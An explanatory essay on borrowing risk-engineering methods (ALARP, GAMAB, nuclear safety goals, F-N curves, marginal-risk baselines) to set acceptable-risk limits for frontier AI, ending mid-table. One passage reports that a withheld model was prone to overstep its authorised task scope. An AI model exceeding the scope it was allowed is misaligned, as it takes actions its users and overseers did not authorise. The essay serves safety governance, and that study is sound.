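# Deciding how safe AI must be: what risk engineering offers, and why past technologies do not forecast the outcome

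## What risk engineering is and what AI could borrow from it

Risk engineering is the set of methods that engineers in nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and other hazardous industries use to decide how much risk a system may carry and to check whether it stays within that limit. Someone now has to make the same kind of decision about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, when a company wants to train a new system and again when it wants to release it. Nobody can show that the risk is zero, so "safe" has to allow for some risk.

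Two developers made such decisions publicly in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, declined to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. Jain said there was a trade-off, because OpenAI also wants a model that keeps going when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had separately paused training of its most capable models that month and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps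 News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as ready to wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Both companies may well have decided correctly, but an outsider cannot work out from "the bar" or "satisfied" which harm they had in mind, how likely they thought it was, or what likelihood they would have accepted. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with OpenAI's decision but objects to OpenAI making it, given how much money there is in having the best model on the market. A limit stated in advance would let somebody else check the decision, though it would not remove that incentive.

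### Hazard, risk and "safe enough"

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as steam under pressure or a model that can break into computer networks. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define risk this way in their Guide 51, on which many product-safety standards are based. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses almost the same definition for AI, combining the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse with the potential severity of their outcomes.

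Probability and consequence can be combined without multiplying them. A 1 in 10 yearly chance of one death and a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year, but few people would regulate the two alike. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, a discussion paper for the Society for Risk Analysis, caution that expected losses are informative for large populations and for the risk to an individual, but not otherwise. One alternative they list is a set of triplets (s, p, c), each giving a scenario, its probability and its consequence, which would show the million deaths separately from their low probability.

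Engineers also distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for when someone may take a risk. It can be a numerical limit, or a rule such as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which the operator keeps reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. Amodei has offered a looser criterion, and only Anthropic can tell whether it is met. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but he wrote in an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

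With these terms, we can follow Guide 51 and define "safety" as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. For a whole society, *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science* splits this definition into a risk that analysts assess reproducibly and a social consensus on the level of risk people will not tolerate. Engineers can work on the first part, but they cannot settle the second by measurement.

### The five stages, with a valve

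Standards differ in detail, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds five core stages in most of them: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. An example from MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* shows what each stage contributes. A former ExxonMobil engineer wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its opposition to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In the example, a refinery valve emits steam that can scald the worker who opens it. The engineer made up the 1 in 10 chance in step 3, and the later probabilities are also invented, but the arithmetic is standard.

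1. Plan. The engineers fix the scope (this valve, one year, the people who work beside it) and the criterion. MIRI's engineer puts the highest single risk that the industry routinely accepts at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. Take that as the limit.
2. Identify. They list what could go wrong: the worker opens the valve, stands in the path of the steam and gets burned. The list should include events with no record of having happened, since otherwise the rare and severe ones drop out.
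3. Analyse. Suppose the valve has a 1 in 10 chance of scalding someone in a year, and 1 scald in 100 is fatal. The inherent risk of a death is then 1/10 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000 a year.
4. Evaluate. That is ten times the limit, so the engineers cannot accept it as it stands. A company might tolerate such a risk for a while, under close watch, until it can schedule the repair.
5. Reduce. They fit a pipe that carries the steam away and works 19 times out of 20. The residual risk is 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the limit.

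The order matters. Had the engineers chosen their limit after step 3, they could have picked one that the valve already met.

The answer also depends on what the engineers know about the pipe. A pipe can clog without anyone noticing until the steam needs to escape. Reliability engineers call this a hidden failure, in contrast to an evident one such as a flat tyre on a moving car. If nobody inspects the pipe, the engineers can't rely on their assumption about its condition. If the chance that it has clogged is really 1 in 5, the residual risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, even though the valve is the same.

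Each stage has a counterpart for AI, but some fit badly. Unlike a valve, which has one job, a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, and what it can do varies with the prompt and the tools connected to it. Planning therefore has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They add that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, and that some safety practices emerging among frontier developers may undermine the established process.

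Analysis is harder still. Safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of the plant, while AI developers have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. The Astra decision is a fairly good example of this gap. Jackson reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests (tests of whether it behaves as people intend) and was more prone to overstep its task. That tendency is a hazard. To assess the risk, someone has to estimate how often it would lead to harm once millions of people were using the model, and how bad the harm would be. OpenAI may have made such an estimate, but the explanation that CBS News quotes mentions only the behaviour and the bar.

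### Aven's account of risk science

The most developed explanation of why a procedure for valves could apply to software that learns comes from Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher who led an expert group for the Society for Risk Analysis. *Core Subjects of Risk Analysis* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field's knowledge into two types. Applied risk analysis, or type A, produces knowledge about a particular activity, such as the use of a drug, the design of a bridge or a changing climate. Generic risk analysis, or type B, produces concepts, principles and methods for assessing, communicating and managing risk in any activity. Type A knowledge would include the finding that this valve scalds someone about one year in ten, and type B would include the principle that one should compare the residual risk with a limit fixed beforehand. AI might borrow type B knowledge because,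 as the group puts it, it is "relevant across different applications".

Aven's wider programme emphasises type B. The abstract of *An Emerging New Risk Analysis Science* (Aven, 2017) describes a shift in aim from accurate prediction to knowledge of how to understand and handle risk. This shift has its background in an old dispute over whether risk assessment is scientific. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, Alvin Weinberg and Robert Cumming concluded that risk assessment is not a scientific method in the traditional sense, because it involves questions that science cannot answer, such as how likely a very rare event is. Aven and colleagues reply that one can also treat an assessment as a description of what people know and do not know, and judge it by whether repeating it gives the same result (reliability) and whether it describes what it is meant to describe (validity).

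The reply suits AI, where nobody can offer accurate predictions. Its drawback is that two teams can repeat an assessment, agree with each other, and describe their ignorance faithfully, yet still have no idea whether the system will hurt anyone. An honest description of ignorance is useful, but a regulator who must approve or reject a system will need a rule for acting on it.

One product of type B work is a fuller description of risk that includes the consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them, and the background knowledge behind both. Suppose two engineers each report a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death, one based on records from thousands of similar valves and the other on a hunch. A decision-maker who sees only the probabilities cannot tell which estimate has better support.

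Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of borrowing on a modest scale in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. They reviewed how researchers test AI hiring tools for bias and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty. Three-quarters of the time, researchers reported results without any estimate of variability. An American rule of thumb treats a selection process as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's. In the paper's illustration, a tool with an average ratio of 0.85 passes this test, but a wider spread around the same average raises the chance of an unfair outcome by more than 60%. The paper borrows the practice of measuring uncertainty from risk science, without using accident rates from other industries.

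Aven's account is one of several. Antonsen, Aven and Haavik (2025) note in *Reflections on Research Risk Science and Risk Science* that the term "risk science" has only recently come into common use, and that the field's relation to other sciences is still unsettled. For AI, the label matters little, because the distinction between the two kinds of knowledge would be just as useful if risk analysis were a craft rather than a science.

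### Borrowing a method and borrowing a result

People who cite other industries when discussing AI may be borrowing either those industries' way of reasoning or their record of how often things went wrong. The reasoning involves setting a limit beforehand, putting barriers between the hazard and the people it could harm, and placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

A reference class is the set of past cases among which a forecaster counts a new case, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. For the valve, the class might be all valves of the same design in similar service, and the base rate the share of them that scalded someone in a given year. Aven and colleagues hold that a probability of this sort, a long-run frequency, needs justifying, and that one can construct it where the situation repeats. Valves meet that condition, but MIRI's engineer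 remarks that nobody can begin a sentence about superintelligent machines with "in 9 out of the last 10 cases". Anyone who wants a base rate for advanced AI has to find a broader class, such as powerful technologies in general, or inventions that alarmed the experts of their day. An outcome forecast is a prediction, reassuring or alarming, of how AI will turn out, based on how such earlier technologies turned out.

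Borrowing a method needs a different justification from borrowing a result. Someone who borrows a method has to show that it suits the decision: developers can supply the information it requires, inspectors can test the barriers, and the people at risk could accept the limit. Showing this doesn't justify borrowing a result, which requires evidence that AI resembles the earlier cases in whatever made them turn out as they did. For example, a regulator can require a risk limit like those used for nuclear power without taking a view on whether AI will have a similar accident record.

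The Manhattan Project offers both a method and a result that people could apply to AI. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the version of the story that MIRI reproduces, Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the calculated probability was above 3 in 1,000,000. Using that figure as a standard for AI developers borrows the method, though one can argue about whether it is too strict. Someone who argues that fears about AI will come to nothing because the physicists' fear did is borrowing the result instead.

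Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, already applies risk engineering to AI without relying on a historical record. Its *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* acknowledges that AI lacks much of the experience and historical data available for established technologies. Companies had reported no AI incidents to Havtil, but nobody had yet written criteria for reporting them, so the lack of reports could hardly serve as a base rate. Havtil nonetheless told the industry in May 2025 that its requirements for risk and barrier management apply to AI, and it argued that the greater uncertainty calls for more caution. Its task is easier than a frontier developer's because the AI it oversees goes into installations that already have barriers and are run by companies that already answer to a safety regulator.

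The method itself is also hard to apply to AI. Step 3 of the valve example relied on frequencies, and the later steps can't be done without them. MIRI's engineer thinks that traditional risk assessment "mostly" fails for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI, and keeps its concepts largely as aids to intuition. OpenAI is somewhat more hopeful. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company withheld Astra, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The ideal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new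 complexity emerges at each level of capability. A developer who borrows the method therefore has to get the numbers for step 3 from something other than an accident record, or use an acceptance criterion that doesn't need them.

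## Choosing a rule for acceptable risk

The acceptance criterion also determines which numbers a developer has to produce. To show that its system meets a limit on yearly deaths, the developer has to estimate the system's total risk. To show that a new system is no worse than an old one, it only has to compare them. Under ALARP, it has to estimate how much each further safeguard would reduce the risk. Some criteria need no probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which engineers can check by working out what happens when each part fails.

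The choice is also ethical, because those who bear a risk, those who profit from it and those who would pay to reduce it are often different people. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that a criterion may rest on utility, fairness or human rights, and that the ethical view behind it is rarely stated.

### Inferring the answer from what people already do

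In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using the historical record to determine acceptable risk, a method called revealed preferences. He assumed that society had reached a roughly optimal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error, so accident statistics would show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, list his main findings. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, and people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

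If the cube law held, doubling an activity's benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable. Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's own data and got different laws. For voluntary activities the exponent was 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about 3.5. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had placed the one for natural hazards arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. Without that point the exponent was about 6, so doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by about 64. The two fitted curves cross, so they cannot differ by a constant factor such as 1,000.

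Starr's inputs also depended on the method used to estimate them. He had found a cube law in miners' wages, but the relationship became roughly linear once Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would earn for the same work without the danger. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but another reasonable method gives about $100. Otway and Cohen did not claim that their own curves were right, because there were too few data points to justify fitting any.

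Better data would not remove their broader objections. People act on the risk they perceive rather than the actual risk that the statistics measure, and past attitudes may not last as technology keeps changing society.

Both problems affect AI. Many people use chatbots, which on Starr's reasoning would count as accepting the risk. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe probably has no view on whether the company's next model could help somebody make a weapon. Giving up the chatbot wouldn't protect them from that weapon either, so they bear this larger risk involuntarily even though they chose to use the product.

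### Asking people

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how much risk would be acceptable. The participants saw little systematic relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit, and they generally thought current risks were too high. This is a problem for Starr's approach, because a balance that people consider wrong cannot show what they find acceptable. Other researchers repeated the study with a more diverse American group almost 40 years later. The ranking of risks had hardly changed, and dread and uncertainty still explained most of it.

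People's answers about acceptable risk are only as good as their understanding of the question. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, concedes that people need intensive interviews to form an informed judgement about such trade-offs, so it is impossible to ask everyone about everything. He thinks surveys can provide general guidance at most, but he trusts experts' guesses about public opinion even less, because experts disagree about what the public wants.

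Most polls about AI don't provide a limit on acceptable risk. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found in November 2026 that 65% of Australians thought AI's potential risks outweighed its benefits, up from 52% in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Someone could give that answer because they think the risk is huge, or because they think the risk is small and the benefit smaller. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey that asked about tolerance more directly. A majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the survey. This result doesn't provide a numerical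 limit either, because respondents may set their tolerance at different levels.

### The SARA survey and the "4,000 times" gap

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland (UQ), does not say in the article how the team recruited respondents, so it is unclear how far the percentages apply to Australians in general. UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats the headline figures and dates the technical report to 26 November 2025.

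Noetel puts aviation's risk at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Those two figures are consistent, since airlines carry about 4.5 billion passengers a year. He writes that expert assessments of AI's risk are at least 4,000 times higher, and that those of AI experts are 30,000 times higher.

The article's illustration suggests that the factor of 4,000 compares yearly deaths with yearly deaths, not a yearly risk with a per-flight risk. Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. If each carried 330 people (an assumption, as he gives no number), about 600,000 people would die each year, which is 4,000 times 150. Using the per-flight risk instead would have made little difference. Among 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each person, or some 2,250 times the risk of one flight.

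It is much less clear how the forecasts lead to 600,000 deaths a year. Noetel cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. At 2%, a catastrophe that killed everyone would have an expected toll of 160 million people. Spread over 75 years, that is 2.1 million a year, about 14,000 times aviation's toll. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the ratio would be about 1,400. The published ratio of 4,000 lies between these two, but the article does not give the death toll used to calculate it. Anyone who accepts the forecasts should probably accept that the ratio is in the thousands, but 4,000 is not a measurement. An average up to 2100 is also a poor guide to the risk Australians "currently face", in the article's words, because the danger may be concentrated in later years.

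The survey's questions about trade-offs may be more useful to a regulator than the aviation question. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would, then at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would accept a risk far greater than that of flying in exchange for those benefits.

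### People accept options, not risks

Those respondents need not be confused. Fischhoff argued in 1994 that people choose among courses of action, each with its own risks and benefits, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may take the extra risk of overtaking a slow car to save time, and the same driver may put off a trip home until well after the bars have closed because waiting is little trouble. Neither decision reveals a fixed level of risk that the driver accepts. Fischhoff therefore suggested avoiding the phrase "acceptable level of risk". He also thought it indefensible to set one level for all technologies unless somebody had decided, on principle, to ignore everything else about them.

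For AI, this means nobody can judge whether the risk of releasing a model is acceptable without knowing the alternatives. The developer might release it today, wait for six more weeks of safety work, or offer it only to customers it has vetted. A risk worth taking if the only alternative were never to release the model could be foolish if six more weeks of work would halve it.

Fischhoff objected to choosing among options by adding up the costs and benefits of each and picking the best total, because a total does not show who gets what. A landfill that takes hazardous waste from a whole region can bring a small benefit to many people and a large loss to those living next to it. Economists sometimes defend such projects by arguing that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but this principle does not require the winners to pay. Fischhoff proposed instead that a technology is acceptable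 if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society.

This is a hard test for frontier AI. A company's shareholders and heaviest users may gain a great deal, while someone who never uses the product bears the same chance of dying in a catastrophe. Among 8 billion people, any given model will surely leave somebody worse off. Fischhoff would not ban every technology that failed the test, but would require either a better deal for the people it affects or a reason to exempt it. People could be compensated with money or by reducing some other risk they face. An AI developer might, for instance, pay for better defences against pandemics, which would protect people who never use its models. It would have to do so in advance, because nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

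### ALARP and gross disproportion

ALARP is a cost-benefit rule weighted towards safety. It grew out of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and Koessler and colleagues report that nuclear, aerospace and maritime bodies elsewhere have adopted it. Regulators usually apply it between two limits. They reject any risk above the upper limit, whatever it would cost to reduce, and require no further reduction below the lower one. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year. Between the limits, the operator may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

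Under ALARP, an operator can reject a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs £3 million and is expected to save one life, which the government values at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. British regulators have not fixed a general ratio, but suggested ratios range from about 2 for low risks to 10 for high ones.

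An AI developer under ALARP would have to list the safeguards it had rejected and show that each would cost grossly more than it was worth. For a safeguard that would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the calculation goes as follows.

1. With 8 billion people alive, the safeguard saves 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives.
2. British government departments value preventing one death at about £2 million, and they revise the figure as prices and incomes change. At that rate the safeguard is worth 8,000 × £2 million = £16 billion. At £2.5 million a life it would be worth £20 billion.
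3. If "gross" means ten times the benefit, the developer could have to spend up to £160 billion before it was entitled to refuse.

The £16 billion comes to £2 for each person alive, in return for a one-in-a-million cut in that person's chance of dying. Britain already values small improvements in safety at this rate, so the sum is less extravagant than it looks. Applying a British value to the whole world is a moral choice, though, and an analyst who used lower values for poorer countries would get a smaller total.

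Running the calculation backwards shows how little a delay must reduce the risk to justify its cost. Suppose that waiting six weeks to release a model costs its developer £3 billion. That is the value of 1,500 lives, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 5 million. No existing test of a model could detect an improvement that small, so neither the developer nor an inspector could measure whether the delay had achieved it.

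ALARP also gives the people at risk no say. The operator estimates the benefit of each safeguard and pays for it, so it has a motive to judge the next one too expensive, and someone independent has to check that judgment. In established industries, the reviewer can compare it with recognised good practice, but good practice in frontier AI is still forming. Koessler and colleagues also mention complaints that ALARP is vague, leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

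### When the stakes are unbounded

One objection to the extinction example is that stakes this large make any cost look reasonable. At £2 million each, 8 billion lives are worth £16,000 trillion, well over a century of the world's economic output. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would justify spending £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. If the analyst also counts everyone who might live in the future, the sums grow without obvious limit, and a developer could never show that a safeguard cost too much.

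Part of the reply is that high stakes alone do not justify spending billions on a speculative safeguard. Someone also has to show that the safeguard lowers the probability of extinction, and by how much. If the evidence cannot distinguish a cut of one in a million from a cut of one in a billion, the justified spending lies somewhere between £16 billion and £16 million.

Safety measures can also lead to deaths by delaying AI's benefits. Suppose advanced AI would save a million people a year through better medicine. A year's delay would then mean a million more deaths, and would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. A safety measure also competes for money with other ways of making extinction less likely, such as monitoring for new diseases. They all aim to prevent the same loss, so the comparison depends on how much each pound spent reduces the probability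 of extinction.

The £2 million figure is also unsuited to risks this large, because it reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk. At that rate, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth £20,000 per person, which is more than most people in the world earn in a year and so more than they could pay. For risks of that size, regulators have the upper limit, above which they do not consider the cost of reduction.

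These replies work fairly well as long as the calculation covers people alive today. They are weaker if all future generations count, because then even a million lives lost to delay look small beside a tiny change in the chance of extinction. An analyst can ignore probabilities below some cut-off, or cap the value of the future, but any particular cut-off or cap is hard to defend. A developer could also use the same arithmetic to justify releasing a model with serious known dangers, by claiming that it would help prevent extinction from some other cause. ALARP alone is therefore a poor rule for extinction-sized risks, and it needs an upper limit on total risk as well.

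### At least as good as the existing system

The French railway rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. This avoids putting a price on life. Designers may accept more risk in one part of the system if they make up for it in another. They need to know which of the two systems is safer, and that is often easier to find out than how safe either one is.

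The rule works reasonably well for narrow uses of AI. If a hospital wants software to read scans, it can compare how many tumours the software misses with how many its radiologists miss. The patients already accept, or at least use, the existing service, and they are the ones who benefit if the new one is better.

A general-purpose model has no obvious predecessor. The regulator could compare it with the developer's previous model, but that model may never have been shown to be acceptable, and GAMAB would carry forward any mistake made in allowing it. The regulator could instead compare it with the people who now do the same work, but no single group of workers writes software, gives medical advice and searches for security flaws for millions of users at once. A new model might also be less likely than the old one to give harmful medical advice but better at breaking into computer networks.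 To judge whether it is "overall" at least as good, someone has to weigh these two dangers against each other, and they may fall on different people.

The unit of risk also matters. Suppose a new model is half as likely as the old one to cause serious harm per use, but people use it three times as often. It passes if the regulator measures risk per use, yet total harm rises by half.

### Adding a thousandth to the background risk

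In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals that compare the risk from a nuclear plant with the other risks people face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A parallel goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. As Koessler and colleagues describe, the commission uses these goals when judging whether to impose new general requirements on the industry, not when licensing individual plants.

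The usual calculation puts the background risk of accidental death in the United States at about 5 in 10,000 a year. One thousandth of that is 1 in 2 million. Applying that limit to AI and the whole world population would allow about 4,000 expected deaths a year.

Those 4,000 deaths a year could be separate deaths, or the average that results from a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million that everybody dies together. A regulator who cared about the difference could limit the risk of extinction to 0.1% of the extinction risk from natural disasters. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year (an invented figure), the limit would be 1 in 100 million, which is 50 times stricter. The same 0.1% can therefore produce very different limits, depending on what the regulator counts as background risk.

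Another difficulty is that AI's risks aren't local. Few Americans live close to several nuclear plants, so the risks allowed for each plant rarely add up to much more for any one person. But everyone is exposed to the risks from every widely available model. If 100 models each used up an allowance of 0.1%, together they would add 10% to the background risk.

Consent and benefit are also hard to settle. People near a nuclear plant can take part in local hearings and may get jobs or electricity from it. Most people at risk from an AI model have no such forum, and they may live in a country where the company does no business. The 0.1% goal is meant to make the added risk too small for consent and benefit to matter much, but that works only if someone can estimate a risk as low as 1 in 2 million a year.

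### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The nuclear goals limit marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, rather than total risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold for AI might take the same form. It could require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage not increase by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit means little unless it specifies the baseline for measuring the increase.

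Some developers measure the risk a model adds against a baseline that includes models their rivals have already released. Suppose that without frontier AI the chance of a devastating cyberattack is 1% a year, and that each developer may release a model if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. The first release raises the chance to 1.1%, and the second developer then takes 1.1% as its baseline. After ten such releases the chance has doubled to 2%, though every developer has kept to the limit.

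In a starker case, suppose there are only two companies. Either company's model alone would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, and having both available would raise it no further, because an attacker needs only one. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, because the other's is available anyway. Their marginal risks therefore add up to zero, even though the two models together have tripled the chance of an attack.

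The comparison with rivals has some merit. Fischhoff advised comparing options, and if company B will keep its model on the market regardless, company A cannot bring the risk back to 1% by withholding its own. It might only give up the benefits. This reasoning is weaker when company B is waiting to see what company A does, or when A's release would make it easier for others to build something similar.

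A regulator with authority over both companies can require safeguards on both models or keep both off the market, so it has no reason to treat either model as part of the background risk. It should measure each release against a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, and limit the total risk that all developers together may add. In the two-company case, a limit of half a percentage point would rule out both models, whichever company released first. The regulator would still have to decide how to divide the allowance among competitors, and a company outside its jurisdiction could use up the allowance.

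## Turning the rule into a number

Most of these rules need a number before anyone can apply them. A regulator who wants an upper limit on total risk, or a fixed allowance for all developers to share, has to decide how large it should be. The figures published by regulators of other hazards are a natural place to start, but their units are easy to confuse.

### What the existing limits measure

The strictest-looking figure, one in a billion, comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on designing airliner systems. The nuclear figures come from *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 consultation draft by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the reasoning behind the nuclear figures and adds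 a limit for chemical sites. NASA's limit, set out in *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*, applies to the companies that fly its astronauts to the International Space Station. The bridge figure is the target on which the American highway design code is based.

| What the limit covers | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each catastrophic failure condition in a US airliner | 1 in 1 billion | per flight-hour |
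| Death of any one person from a UK nuclear accident | 1 in 10,000 (upper), 1 in 1 million (lower) | per year |
| UK nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 (upper), 1 in 10 million (lower) | per site per year |
| UK chemical accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | per site per year |
| Death or serious injury of a NASA crew member | 1 in 270 | per 210-day mission |
| Failure of a US highway bridge | about 1 in 4,300 | per 75-year life |

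These figures cover different periods, so they can't be ranked without conversion. Spread over 75 years, the bridge target is about 1 in 320,000 a year, which is stricter than the upper nuclear limit, although it looks looser before conversion.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each "catastrophic failure condition", not to the whole aeroplane. Such a condition is a failure that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. If an airliner had 100 of these conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total would be 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would then have a 1 in 3,300 chance of a catastrophic failure each year, and a passenger who flew ten hours a year would face a yearly risk of one in a million. The FAA adds that its values are not goals for the accident rate, which also depends on pilots and weather.

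NASA's limit of 1 in 270 over 210 days averages about 7 in 10 million per hour, only about seven times the total for the airliner's 100 failure conditions. The unconverted limits differ by a factor of 3.7 million because NASA's covers the full 210 days, while aviation's covers one failure condition for one hour. The hourly average is a poor guide to any particular hour because launch and re-entry are much more dangerous than most of the time in orbit.

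A developer could exploit the choice of unit without misreporting anything. If a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow a catastrophe every day, even though the limit resembles aviation's. A developer who ran a dangerous experiment for one week could also make its risk look 52 times smaller by averaging it over a year. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on such averaging or on the short duration of a risk.

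Regulators also apply their limits with some flexibility. HSE calls its figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense. ONR's figures have no legal status. A nuclear operator above the upper limit may keep operating for a while if it can show that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term. The shuttle's estimated risk was 1 in 90 per mission near the end of the programme, and *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* reports a safety panel's finding that its successors might not meet the 1 in 270 required by their contracts.

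The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times its one-in-a-billion limit, but it does not normally rely on the calculation alone. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail during a flight and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. An AI regulator who copied only the number would miss the stronger half of the rule. Under an equivalent requirement, an AI developer would have to assume that its filter for dangerous requests fails and show what else would prevent a disaster.

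### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk works well for a hazard that threatens the people near it. If a plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, it causes one expected death every 1,000 years. An AI system that could cause extinction exposes everyone, and each person's chance of dying in an extinction equals the chance of extinction. The same limit would therefore allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, or 8,000 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. At the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of extinction would reach about 1% over a century.

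HSE notes that even if the average risk to each person is low, the total across a population may be more than society would accept. It therefore has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once, which it developed using F-N curves. An F-N curve gives the highest tolerable yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts draw it on axes where each step multiplies by ten, and the slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be.

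With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. This counts every life equally, however many people die together. With a slope of −2, the accident must be a hundred times rarer, which suits a society that considers one disaster with 1,000 deaths much worse than 1,000 separate deaths. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, considers "annualized life loss", the expected number of deaths a year. Holding that number constant as the possible death toll grows gives a slope of −1.

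HSE's limit for a major industrial site gives one point on the line, 50 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of −1, F × N stays constant at 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01, so F = 0.01/N. With a slope of −2, F × N² stays constant at 1/5,000 × 50² = 0.5, so F = 0.5/N².

| Deaths (N or more) | Yearly limit, slope −1 | Yearly limit, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
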